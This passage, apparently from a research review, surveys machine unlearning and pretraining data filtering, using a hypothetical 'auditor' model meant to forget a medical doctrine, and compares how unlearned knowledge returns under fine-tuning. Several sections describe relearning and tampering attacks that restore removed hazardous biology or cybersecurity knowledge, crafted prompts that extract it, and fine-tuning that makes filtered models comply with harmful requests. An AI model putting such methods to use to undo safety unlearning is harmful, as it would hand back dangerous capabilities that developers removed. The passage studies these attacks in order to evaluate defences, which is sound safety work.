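The finance tests used a model with 27 billion weights and two helpers with 4 billion each. When asked to suggest a company for a given buyer to acquire, the corrected model named far fewer of the real deals it had memorised. For another test, which involved picking airline stocks, the researchers trained the forget model on results from 2014–2016 and the keep model on results from 2022–2024. The correction reduced the large model's preference for the airline that had done better in the earlier period.

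This second test is close to auditing because it concerned a judgement and not just a remembered fact. But the conclusion remains in the large model, and the correction acts only where the two small models predict different next words. An auditor could avoid writing "acid is the cause" and still write three paragraphs on the weaknesses of the bacterial studies, because no single word in those paragraphs is typical of the doctrine. The method is also sensitive to format. If the small models predict that a list will begin with a stock symbol and the large model predicts a company name, the difference between the small models' scores may be mostly noise.

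### Hidden or deleted

Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, unlearning deletes a fact only if the unlearned weights U(θ) contain no information about the answer Y, or I(U(θ); Y) = 0. Suppose a developer trained a model in a world where the World Health Organization was founded in 1949 instead of 1948, then made it unlearn the date. If the date were deleted, the final weights would not differ predictably from those produced by the same process in the real world.

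The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess, and an accepted conclusion usually can be guessed. An auditor's developer could adapt the definition by holding the evidence E fixed and varying only V, the conclusion the profession drew from it. The condition becomes I(U(θ); V | E) = 0, so unlearning should produce the same auditor even if doctors had studied the same patients and concluded that the cause was infection.

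There are reasons to doubt that fine-tuning can make a model unlearn a conclusion. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they had built in or could trace. In one task, a model that could count one letter in a string had to learn to count another. In the training strings, the second letter always outnumbered the first by a fixed amount, so the model could succeed by counting the first letter as before and adding a constant. The researchers found that fine-tuning usually made a thin addition of this kind, which they call a "wrapper", and left the old ability intact. Removing a few weights or artificial neurons often restored the old behaviour.

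Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in two real language models with 7 billion weights each. Part of every layer works somewhat like a store of facts. It holds many lists of numbers, called value vectors, which are the same for every input, and each one makes certain words more likely. The layer multiplies each vector by a coefficient it computes from the input, then adds the results. Training could therefore stop a model from saying "acid" either by altering the vector that makes the word more likely or by bringing that vector's coefficient close to zero.

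To find out which had happened, the researchers made each model unlearn ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, using gradient difference or a preference method related to NPO. They then restored one component at a time from the original model, across five neighbouring layers, and scored how closely the answers matched the original ones, with 1 meaning full recovery.

| Restored from the original model | Recovery score |
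|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 |
| Outputs of the attention components, which move information between words | Above 0.3 in one model and 0.4 in the other |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best |

Restoring the value vectors made almost no difference, so unlearning must have worked by changing something else. The high scores in the last two rows do not prove that the unlearned model could have produced the answer without the restored coefficients, because those coefficients come from a model that can give the answer and may contain part of it.

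Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by using a never-trained model as the baseline. They run the original model on a text, replace its activations at one layer with those of the never-trained model, and measure how far this lowers the logarithm of the answer's probability. They then repeat the swap with the unlearned model's activations. If the first swap lowers it by 2.0 and the second by 0.5, unlearning has erased a quarter of the knowledge at that layer. Averaging this fraction over layers and facts gives a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). As a check, small models trained without 10% or 50% of the forget set scored 0.15 and 0.50, respectively.

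They compared this score with 19 others on 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods. It was the most reliable overall and detected remaining knowledge that some other measures missed. The comparison used facts about invented authors, but the baseline would also suit an auditor checking whether a model had unlearned a conclusion. A model that never saw the ulcer doctrine would still encode the evidence for it, so the score would not count that evidence as a failure to forget.

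Other researchers count some of the same methods as real erasure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts RMU and NPO as erasure because no prompt, password or trigger recovers the answers, and because the paper's internal measure of knowledge falls to the level for things the model never knew. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of their unlearned models and recovered the hazardous answers only slightly more often than chance. Deeb and Roger reply that such classifiers can miss knowledge stored in the weights, since other researchers have extracted answers from RMU models with carefully written prompts. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* acknowledges that light fine-tuning can also restore some of the knowledge.

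Much of the disagreement is about what counts as erased. If nobody retrains an auditor, it may be enough that no prompt makes it repeat the doctrine, though the doctrine could still influence it in other ways. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning barely changed the activations in the first two-thirds of a model's layers, with most of the change in the last third. This suggests that the model still interprets its input much as before, though it doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there.

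### Rebuilding a conclusion from what remains

Even perfect deletion of a sentence may not remove the information in it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes models that inferred facts from hints scattered across their training data. In one experiment, each training example reported the result of a single coin flip, and the model could afterwards state whether the coin was biased. No example contained that conclusion, so deleting any one of them would not have kept the model from reaching it.

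The ulcer doctrine has far more such hints than an isolated fact, such as a stranger's birthday. A model that has unlearned the doctrine may still know that doctors prescribed antacids and that surgeons cut the nerve controlling acid secretion.

Unlearning doesn't need to block every route back to the doctrine, because an auditor is allowed to work it out from evidence such as Dragstedt's experiments. The habit of prescribing antacids, by contrast, mostly reveals the profession's opinion. The nerve operation falls in between, because the decision to operate reflects the doctrine while the patients' recovery is evidence for it.

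### Cutting the paths

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, describe a method called DUMIC that searches for these routes and blocks them. Their example comes from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur is the father of both, and can infer the rest. DUMIC has three stages:

1. **Search.** Starting from Ron, the program asks the model for related people and facts, and repeats the process for each new name until it reaches Ginny. It also extracts names from the model's activations that did not appear in its answers. This raised the number of usable paths by 66% in one model and 18% in another.
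2. **Select.** A second language model checks whether the facts on each path really imply the target. The program then keeps only facts that the first model knows with enough confidence.
3. **Sever.** The program chooses a set of facts that breaks every remaining path at the lowest total cost, where the cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it. If the model is 90% sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 70% sure that he is Ginny's, it cuts the second.

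The developer then applies an existing unlearning method to the target and the chosen facts. Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts from the novels, in models with 27 and 31 billion weights. They compared it with unlearning the targets alone and with unlearning every supporting fact they had found. The table gives the results for NPO with an added retain term. A path scores 1 (fully blocked) if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact.

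| Model | Material unlearned | Facts in forget set | Average blocking score | Answers unchanged on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.56 | 95% |
| | Targets and chosen cuts | 236 | 0.88 | 89% |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.95 | 61% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 100 | 0.39 | 93% |
| | Targets and chosen cuts | 232 | 0.58 | 84% |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 1.00 | 20% |

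Part of the gain came from a larger forget set. When Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 for the cuts. The benefit shrank as they added targets. Averaged over five unlearning methods, the score for Qwen with DUMIC fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search missed more paths for the later targets.

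A model can also get a high blocking score because it is broken, rather than because it has forgotten the conclusion. When the researchers used gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retain term) to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma, the model scored a perfect 1.00. But none of its answers on neighbouring facts stayed the same, and its accuracy on a reasoning test fell from 81% to zero. When they used the same method with the chosen cuts, the model scored 0.69, 90% of its neighbouring answers stayed the same, and its reasoning accuracy was 70%.

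Developers would need to change DUMIC before using it on an auditor, because it blocks every path to the target, including paths made up only of evidence. They could exempt those paths and prevent DUMIC from removing observations on the other paths. DUMIC would then have to break the path from antacids to the doctrine by removing the prescribing habit, and it would keep Dragstedt's finding.

Weak evidence is a harder problem for DUMIC, which looks for short chains of facts that are each enough to establish the target. Thousands of weak hints, such as advertisements for antacids, also support the ulcer doctrine. The second stage would discard all of these hints because none is enough on its own, but together they could still reveal the doctrine, just as the single flips together revealed that the coin was biased.

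## Does an unlearned conclusion return after light fine-tuning?

With most unlearning methods, fine-tuning an auditor model on sample audits or general instructions can restore much of what it seemed to have lost, even if the new examples never mention the lost material. Some methods from 2026 resist this far better, but researchers have tested them on collections of separate facts, which differ from a conclusion that thousands of texts share.

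### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Testing the model by retraining it on the ulcer doctrine itself would risk re-teaching the doctrine. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. One of their datasets, Years, pairs major 20th-century events with their dates. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone infer that Pac-Man came out in 1980.

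Their test has four steps:

1. They divided the facts at random into five groups of 157. Four groups formed a set called T (628 facts), and the fifth formed a set called V.
2. They made Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, unlearn T and V together, written as plain sentences.
3. They retrained the model on T alone, as multiple-choice questions with the correct answers.
4. They tested it on V.

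If unlearning had deleted the dates, the model could only guess at those in V, because neither its weights nor T would contain them. But fine-tuning on T could bring back the dates in V as well if unlearning had only trained the model not to produce such dates, because it could reverse that training.

Deeb and Roger's strict criterion is that a model's weights contain no information about the answer. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, but high accuracy on V means the weights contain a good deal of that information, and accuracy close to guessing suggests they contain little.

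They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining on T)

The original and unlearned models get the same retraining, so gains from practice with the question format do not count as recovery. Suppose that after retraining, the original model answers 80% of V correctly and the unlearned model answers 72%, up from 30%. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%.

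A model that knew none of the dates would still get about 25% of four-option questions right, so complete removal would produce a recovery rate of about 31% (25/80) in this example, not zero. The unlearned model has regained (72 − 25) / (80 − 25), or about 85%, of the original model's advantage over guessing.

For facts learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88% with all three methods they tested: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. The result held for Years, a broad test of general knowledge and questions on hazardous subjects. Even when they applied RMU to Years so strongly that the model lost much of its general knowledge, with accuracy on retained material falling to 25%, retraining still restored most of the dates.

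Models also learn consensus conclusions in pretraining, so this is the more relevant result for an auditor. A consensus conclusion might be even harder to remove than an isolated date, because so many other facts suggest it.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts. They generated random names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them, and ran the same test. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Since no model can score above 100%, the models unlearned with those two methods must have answered fewer than 35% of the questions in V correctly. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods came close to the never-trained standard.

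With an earlier version of this dataset, retraining on T had the opposite result and restored the unlearned information. That version accidentally contained some names twice, with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared.

They suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easier to remove. This fits the thin "wrappers" that Jain and colleagues found in small models. But the birthdays were also random and unconnected to anything else the model knew, and one dataset cannot show which of these differences made them easier to remove. In either case, unlearning an invented fact added by fine-tuning is weak evidence that the same method would remove a century-old doctrine.

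The low recovery rates could also have meant that the test was poor at finding hidden birthdays. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the birthdays remained. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until the model reached 98% accuracy, and then ran unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%, so the test can detect birthdays hidden in this way.

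Retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts (T) and testing it on the rest (V) could still miss facts that are blocked separately in different parts of its weights, because retraining on T would not remove the blocks on V. The test also wouldn't work for an auditor that unlearns only one conclusion, since there would be no T to retrain on. Developers could instead unlearn a batch of medical doctrines, retrain the model on some and test it on the others. But the doctrines would have to be independent, and a capable model could still work some of them out from the evidence.

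### Recovery or re-teaching

Feng and colleagues object that many such tests may teach the model the knowledge they are meant to recover. They used TOFU, a popular set of questions about 200 invented authors, and wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others.

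Accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, even though the authors in the dataset are separate people and learning about some should not help with the rest. Feng and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains accidental patterns. If the correct option were usually the most detailed, for instance, a model could learn to choose it without knowing anything about the author. An unlearned model could improve in the same way, and a tester would mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

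The split between T and V answers part of this objection. For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger ran the necessary control, and the never-trained model scored 31.2%, only about six points above guessing. They had no such control for Years because any suitable model would already have read about the 20th century. Without one, the way they chose the wrong dates might have made some correct ones easier to spot. The recovery rate does not rule this out, because the original model could benefit from the same pattern. However, to explain the results, the pattern would have to raise a model's accuracy from chance almost to the original model's level, a far larger effect than in the birthday control.

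Some recoveries also take so little training that re-teaching is an unlikely explanation. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU had reduced a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%.

But the format of the questions affects how much seems to return. Feng and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers both by the probability of the correct letter and by the average log probability of the words in the correct answer. After fine-tuning, unlearned models tended to regain the original accuracy when scored by letter but did not show the same recovery when scored by words, and this was especially clear with NPO. Retraining also tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data. An auditor writes arguments, so a multiple-choice test could overstate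 how much of the doctrine would return in its reports.

A prompt can also re-teach an unlearned model. In one common test, a program searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes the model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information, enough to encode the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions. A string they optimised on a model that had memorised the questions raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

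The most direct control is to give a never-trained model the same further training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as relations between people, places and things. The training in its test contains none of the forgotten facts. An auditor's developers could use the same comparison:

excess return = unlearned model's score after tuning − never-trained model's score after the same tuning

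Suppose that after tuning on sample audits, the unlearned auditor endorses the ulcer doctrine in 70% of test cases and a never-trained auditor does so in 40%. The excess return is 30 percentage points. The other 40 points could come from the evidence or from what the tuning taught, but not from a memory that unlearning failed to remove. Guessing can roughly substitute for the never-trained model when the test covers historical dates, but it is a poor substitute when the conclusion has evidence behind it.

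Even retraining on the forget set can be informative if a never-trained model gets the same training. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on the TOFU facts they had unlearned. The facts returned more slowly with its method than with older ones, but the never-trained model learned them more slowly still. This difference suggests that the unlearned model had kept something that helped it relearn. *BLADE* (2026) also retrained on the forget set and reports that its method performed worse afterward. It did not give a never-trained model the same training, so the result cannot show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it anew.

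### Tuning that never mentions the conclusion

Fine-tuning on related text can restore an unlearned fact even if the text doesn't state it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned a model on Harry Potter material and then made it unlearn that material. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After they retrained it on excerpts from the books, with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, it answered "Hermione Granger" again.

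Retraining had similar success on TOFU, where an unlearned model could again name an invented author's book after training on questions about the author's other books. In both experiments, the missing words returned in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been shallow, and less often after longer unlearning. On TOFU, success declined after about 40 steps of retraining.

In a simplified experiment, Hu and colleagues found that retraining on one word restored a second more readily if the two had been more strongly correlated in the original data. In medical texts from before the 1980s, "ulcer" and "acid" often appeared together. Fine-tuning an auditor on harmless articles about ulcers might therefore bring "acid" back as the expected cause, even if none of the articles said that acid causes ulcers.

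Avoiding the subject during fine-tuning may not be enough to keep an unlearned conclusion from returning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of training data that shares the unlearned material's subject with data that shares its sentence form. The researchers made models unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tried to restore those authors' full names using either questions about other facts, such as the same authors' birthplaces, or nearly identically worded questions about the full names of different authors.

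Fine-tuning on questions of the same form consistently restored more than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, questions of the same form restored some names within a few updates, while questions about the same authors restored none. The researchers also reran an earlier comparison in which the subject had seemed to matter most, this time giving every dataset the same number of training steps, and most of the subject's advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about the characters.

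Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to repeated wording in the forget set. Many answers began "The full name of the author is", and unlearning reduced the probability of those words more than that of the names. Training on sentences of the same form made those words likely again, and the model then produced the names again too.

Suppose the forget set for an auditor contains many sentences like "The main cause of ulcers is acid." Unlearning might mostly suppress the phrase "The main cause of", and later tuning on "The main cause of scurvy is a lack of vitamin C" could bring back both the phrase and "acid". Sample audits would contain many sentences like the one about scurvy, because an auditor's job is to state causes and verdicts.

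The remedy takes little extra work. Yoon and colleagues had a language model rephrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on this varied set, the names did not return under the same retraining. The models also kept more of their other knowledge, scoring an average of 0.31 on retained authors instead of 0.16. Developers who follow Yang's forget-closure would already have much of the material they need, because they would be collecting paraphrases of the doctrine.

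General instruction tuning can restore knowledge too. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, Klochkov (2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had memorised a set of BBC news articles. Klochkov made the model unlearn some of the articles, then fine-tuned it on a public instruction dataset that was unlikely to overlap with them. The table gives the scores from 0 to 100, and its first three rows show how closely the model's text matched the correct text.

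| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After instruction tuning | Never-trained model, without this tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about forgotten articles | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 | 33.1 |
| Word-for-word completion of forgotten articles | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| Questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| General knowledge | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 | Not measured |

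Instruction tuning restored about three-quarters of the performance the model had lost on questions about the forgotten articles, although it still could not recite them. For an auditor, this is worse than if only the recitation had returned, because a model that had unlearned a textbook on acid and ulcers would again give the textbook's conclusion, even if it could not quote the text.

The new training may have repaired damage that unlearning did to the model's ability to answer questions, and the general knowledge scores support this. But that repair alone should also have raised the score on retained articles a good deal, and that score rose by only 2.2 points, compared with 17.9 for the forgotten ones. Klochkov concludes that the knowledge had remained in the weights. Giving the never-trained model the same instruction tuning would have made the case stronger.

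The model had learned these articles through fine-tuning, like the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study, yet its knowledge of the articles largely returned. Facts added by fine-tuning are therefore not always easy to remove.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines how unrelated training can bring back an erased concept. In experiments on networks that process logical clauses, fine-tuning on other clauses moved the weights almost exactly back along the path that the erasure had taken. This supported the explanation that fine-tuning specifically reverses the erasure, rather than moving the weights more or less at random until the concept becomes recognisable again.

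### Methods that resist relearning

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for this fragility and a method based on it. A model's activations vary across the sentences in the forget set, mostly along a few dominant directions and much less along the many minor ones. Existing unlearning methods mostly change activations along the dominant directions, and retraining on T often reversed more than 90% of that change.

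In a simplified mathematical model, they derive the fraction of the change that retraining reverses in one direction:

fraction reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·t)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c is 0.001 and retraining lasts 50 steps, it reverses 1 − exp(−5), or 99%, of the change in a direction with a variance of 100, but only about 5% in a direction with a variance of 1.

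Minor component unlearning (MCU) subtracts the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so training works mainly on the minor ones. It gave the best results when combined with two other techniques. The first, MLP Breaking, changes the outputs of each layer's fact-storing parts until they no longer resemble the originals. The second, from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), filters out patterns common to many training texts before each weight update, on the assumption that common patterns have little to do with the fact to be unlearned.

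Xiao and colleagues tested these methods on Years, using Deeb and Roger's split between T and V and a closely related model, Llama 3.1. The date scores are the average probability, as a percentage, that the model gave to the correct option.

| Unlearning method | Dates after unlearning | Dates after retraining on T | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.4 | Not reported | 65.1 |
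| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| NPO | 27.9 | 63.4 | 58.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 64.6 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

After retraining, the RMU model had regained about 91% of the original model's advantage over guessing, while the model in the bottom row had only about 14% of it. The same combination also worked on Qwen3-8B, a model from another company, where the score for dates rose only from 30.1 to 30.9.

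A model can appear to resist relearning because unlearning has made its general behaviour collapse. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found this in several models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge and recovered little after retraining. The model in the bottom row lost only 1.3 points of general knowledge, so collapse is an unlikely explanation for its result.

The bottom row is also evidence against Feng and colleagues' objection. If models learned the dates in V from retraining on T, this model should have learned them too, yet its score stayed near 31. MCU might make it harder for a model to learn, but the simpler explanation is that T contains little information about V. In that case, most of what returned in the RMU and NPO models had remained in their weights after unlearning.

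Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, training unlearned models to reproduce the original model's activations on T. This raised the score of a model unlearned with the full combination only from 25.8 to 28.7 on held-out questions about hazardous cybersecurity. The original scored 57.6. However, they had chosen the number of directions to subtract partly by comparing scores after retraining, so the method was tuned to do well on the standard test, and a new kind of retraining might restore more.

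*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) used a milder test, which is closer to what an auditor would undergo. It tuned models on the retain set after unlearning and reports that knowledge removed by its method, JensUn++, did not return. An auditor's developers would want both kinds of test, since they would control the auditor's later training but could not predict all its effects.

MCU may also be badly suited to removing a single conclusion. It finds the dominant directions from what the activations on the forget set have in common. The texts in Years share little more than their form and general subject, and their dates differ. But if the forget set consisted of 10,000 ways of saying that acid causes ulcers, all the texts would share that doctrine. MCU might then subtract the doctrine from the loss and leave it largely intact. Developers could try to avoid this by mixing the ulcer texts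 with texts about many unrelated doctrines before calculating the dominant directions.

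## Is exclusion more durable than unlearning?

Models that never trained on a subject are generally harder to teach it than models that unlearned it, and they do not learn it from fine-tuning on unrelated text. But researchers have tested this on whole subjects, such as medicine, which take a lot of text to learn, whereas one sentence can teach a consensus conclusion. Exclusion therefore has a narrower benefit for an auditor, because it keeps the conclusion out only until someone supplies it or the auditor works it out.

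### Teaching filtered models hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues built their filters for models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker could fine-tune such a model on the papers its developers had removed, so the researchers tested this attack by training their filtered models on the papers behind their keyword list. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while nine of the ten earlier studies they list, including Deeb and Roger's, used at most 1,570 steps. The test questions came from papers of the same kind, so the training material was close to ideal for an attacker.

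For comparison, the researchers gave the same training to an unfiltered model protected with circuit breaking, an unlearning method related to RMU. Circuit breaking changes the model's activations for hazardous text until they are at right angles to the original ones, and leaves those for harmless text unchanged. They chose this method because an earlier comparison had found it the most resistant to tampering.

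Fine-tuning improved every model's score. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the fine-tuning, while the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after training. They call this resistance, and they do not expect filtering to hold against an unlimited amount of good training data.

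The attack had a fairly small gap to close, because the unfiltered model also scored low on hazardous biology. It answered 43.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 35.4% for the strongly filtered model and 25% for guessing. A harder version of the test did not present the options together, and a program compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately. On this version, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strongly filtered model scored 24.4%, which is no better than guessing.

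An auditor's developers choose its later training themselves, so a milder experiment is more relevant to them. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change.

They also trained one filtered model and the unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice texts, after running the keyword filter over them. The filtered model's score rose from 33.9% to 35.8% and the unfiltered model's from 43.6% to 45.6%. Both gained about two points, so the training seems to have mostly improved their test-taking. By contrast, similar training had restored most of the dates that Deeb and Roger's models had unlearned.

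The ulcer auditor's developers could not use WikiText so freely, since an encyclopedia may well include the cause of ulcers. They would have to filter the doctrine out of the fine-tuning data, as O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology out of the practice questions.

### Counting medical tokens

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU on medicine. They fine-tuned their models on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted the tokens each model needed before it predicted new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. In their largest models, the results depended heavily on the kind of filter:

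| Method | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Deleting medical documents | 1.5 |
| Masking medical tokens | 3 |
| Removing medical tokens | 13 |

The researchers summarise this as a tenfold advantage for filtering, but only token removal was that much more durable. Deleting whole documents was only slightly more durable than unlearning. RMU also performed worse relative to filtering as the models grew, which matters because a useful auditor would be far larger than any of these models.

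Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar test on models with up to about 1 billion weights. Their filter deleted the training documents that were most strongly medical, up to 20% of all tokens. They then tried to strengthen the filter with suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the deleted documents, which makes their text less probable.

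In the largest models, the filter alone gave little protection. The filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed after only 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel. Adding RMU raised this to 0.15 million, and adding suppression raised it to 2.09 million. Token filtering alone took 0.23 million.

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so they measured what unlearning adds to exclusion. They did not test unlearning alone, so these figures don't show that RMU is more durable than filtering. When Rathi and Radford used RMU as an alternative to filtering, it was the weakest of the four methods.

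### Medical prose and medical facts

A filtered model resisted 305 million tokens of retraining in one study but only 0.10 million in another, about 3,000 times fewer. The models and subjects differed, but the gap is probably mainly due to what the researchers measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer difficult questions. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting tokens once their model could predict the words of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model.

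Most words in a medical paper don't state medical facts. A model can learn to complete sentences like "Patients were randomly assigned to two groups" from a few papers, with little knowledge of medicine. Its loss then falls, even if it still hasn't learned what causes ulcers.

The filtered models were also still fairly good at predicting medical prose. In models with 521 million weights, filtering raised the loss on PubMed by only 0.23, so the model gave the actual words about 21% less probability on average. It raised the loss on the correct answers to medical questions by 1.37, so the words in those answers were about a quarter as probable as in the unfiltered model.

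Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on medical answers again once each model's PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's. The table shows how far this medical-answer loss was above the unfiltered model's original level, for models with 521 million weights.

| Method | Medical answers before fine-tuning | PubMed tokens needed | Medical answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | 0.12 million | +1.54 |
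| Token filtering | +2.64 | 0.18 million | +2.34 |
| Document filtering with RMU | +5.35 | 0.16 million | +1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +5.33 | 1.58 million | +2.32 |

In the first row, fine-tuning closed the gap on medical prose but did not narrow the gap on medical answers. The model had learned the style of medical papers without learning the medicine. This is consistent with the result for hazardous biology, where the test measured factual knowledge.

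The row for RMU is the most useful for comparing the two routes. Before fine-tuning, RMU had raised the loss on medical answers by about 4 points beyond the effect of filtering. After fine-tuning on 0.16 million tokens, less than 0.1 of that was left, but the effect of filtering remained.

The last two rows also show that a model's apparent ignorance before fine-tuning poorly predicts how long that ignorance will last. RMU and suppression produced almost the same loss on medical answers, but the model with suppression needed ten times as many tokens to reach the unfiltered model's PubMed loss. Rathi and Radford found a similar problem. RMU started with about three times the loss of token removal, but most of that gap disappeared within a few steps. Developers who want to know whether an auditor will remain ignorant have to fine-tune a copy and test it again.

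These results have limits. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. Small models learn facts slowly, so some of the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found may come from their models' small size. Rathi and Radford suggest that much larger models might acquire a dangerous ability from the few samples that slip through a filter, or from a few examples in a prompt. None of the three studies tested the combination of methods Xiao and colleagues used to keep most unlearned dates from returning, so exclusion's lead over the best unlearning methods may be smaller than its lead over RMU and circuit breaking.

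### Why resistance matters less for one conclusion

Resistance to relearning is valuable when the subject is large and good training material is hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the datasets and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create. An attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on similar material, and might give up.

The sentence "Excess acid causes ulcers" is enough to teach an auditor the ulcer doctrine. The 0.10 million tokens that the filtered model needed for medical prose could hold that sentence more than 10,000 times. These studies did not test how many times a model must train on a sentence to learn it, but the number is surely far smaller than that, and a model can use a sentence in its prompt immediately. Neither exclusion nor unlearning will stop the auditor from learning the doctrine this way if it can still read.

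The audit question usually has to state the conclusion, so even an auditor trained on perfectly filtered data will eventually see the doctrine. Its developers can still withhold the fact that nearly all doctors accept the doctrine, for example by asking about acid, infection and diet in the same neutral terms.

Developers do need to prevent the conclusion from returning by accident, and exclusion has a clear advantage in this. Harmless articles or sample audits may revive the conclusion in an auditor that has unlearned it, and developers can't tell whether they will by reading the new training data. If the auditor never learned the conclusion, developers only have to check the new text for it. That check can fail, but both developers and outsiders can repeat it.

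This advantage depends on how complete the exclusion was. If a thousand passages stating the doctrine slip past the filter, the auditor may have learned it weakly, and later training could strengthen it. The filtered models scored about 35% on multiple-choice questions, so they may have learned some biology. When O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the models' activations to elicit correct answers, the filtered models did much better on multiple-choice questions, but they did not improve when the options were removed. The researchers suspect that the disturbance brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, the models had learned little biology, but the test cannot rule out that they had learned more.

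An auditor may also infer the conclusion from the new texts during fine-tuning. Developers can accept an inference from evidence such as Dragstedt's finding, but not one from doctors' prescribing habits.

### Knowledge and inclinations

Filtering worked well against knowledge of biology but has worked poorly against some other targets, such as compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion weights, one of which other researchers had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. When both were fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, the filtered model resisted only slightly better than the unfiltered one. It was also much easier to mislead with examples in the prompt.

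The researchers suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data. It would then work less well against a general tendency, such as a willingness to comply, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

A model that has never read about Dragstedt's experiments cannot describe them, but it can endorse a doctrine without such specific knowledge. Suppose developers fine-tune an ulcer auditor on 500 sample audits, 450 of which approve the conclusion under review. The auditor could learn to approve any conclusion without learning anything about ulcers. This would raise the copying share λ just as remembering the doctrine would, and leaving the doctrine out of pretraining would not prevent it. Developers could reduce the risk by including equal numbers of sound and unsound conclusions in the sample audits.

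### Attempts to strengthen exclusion

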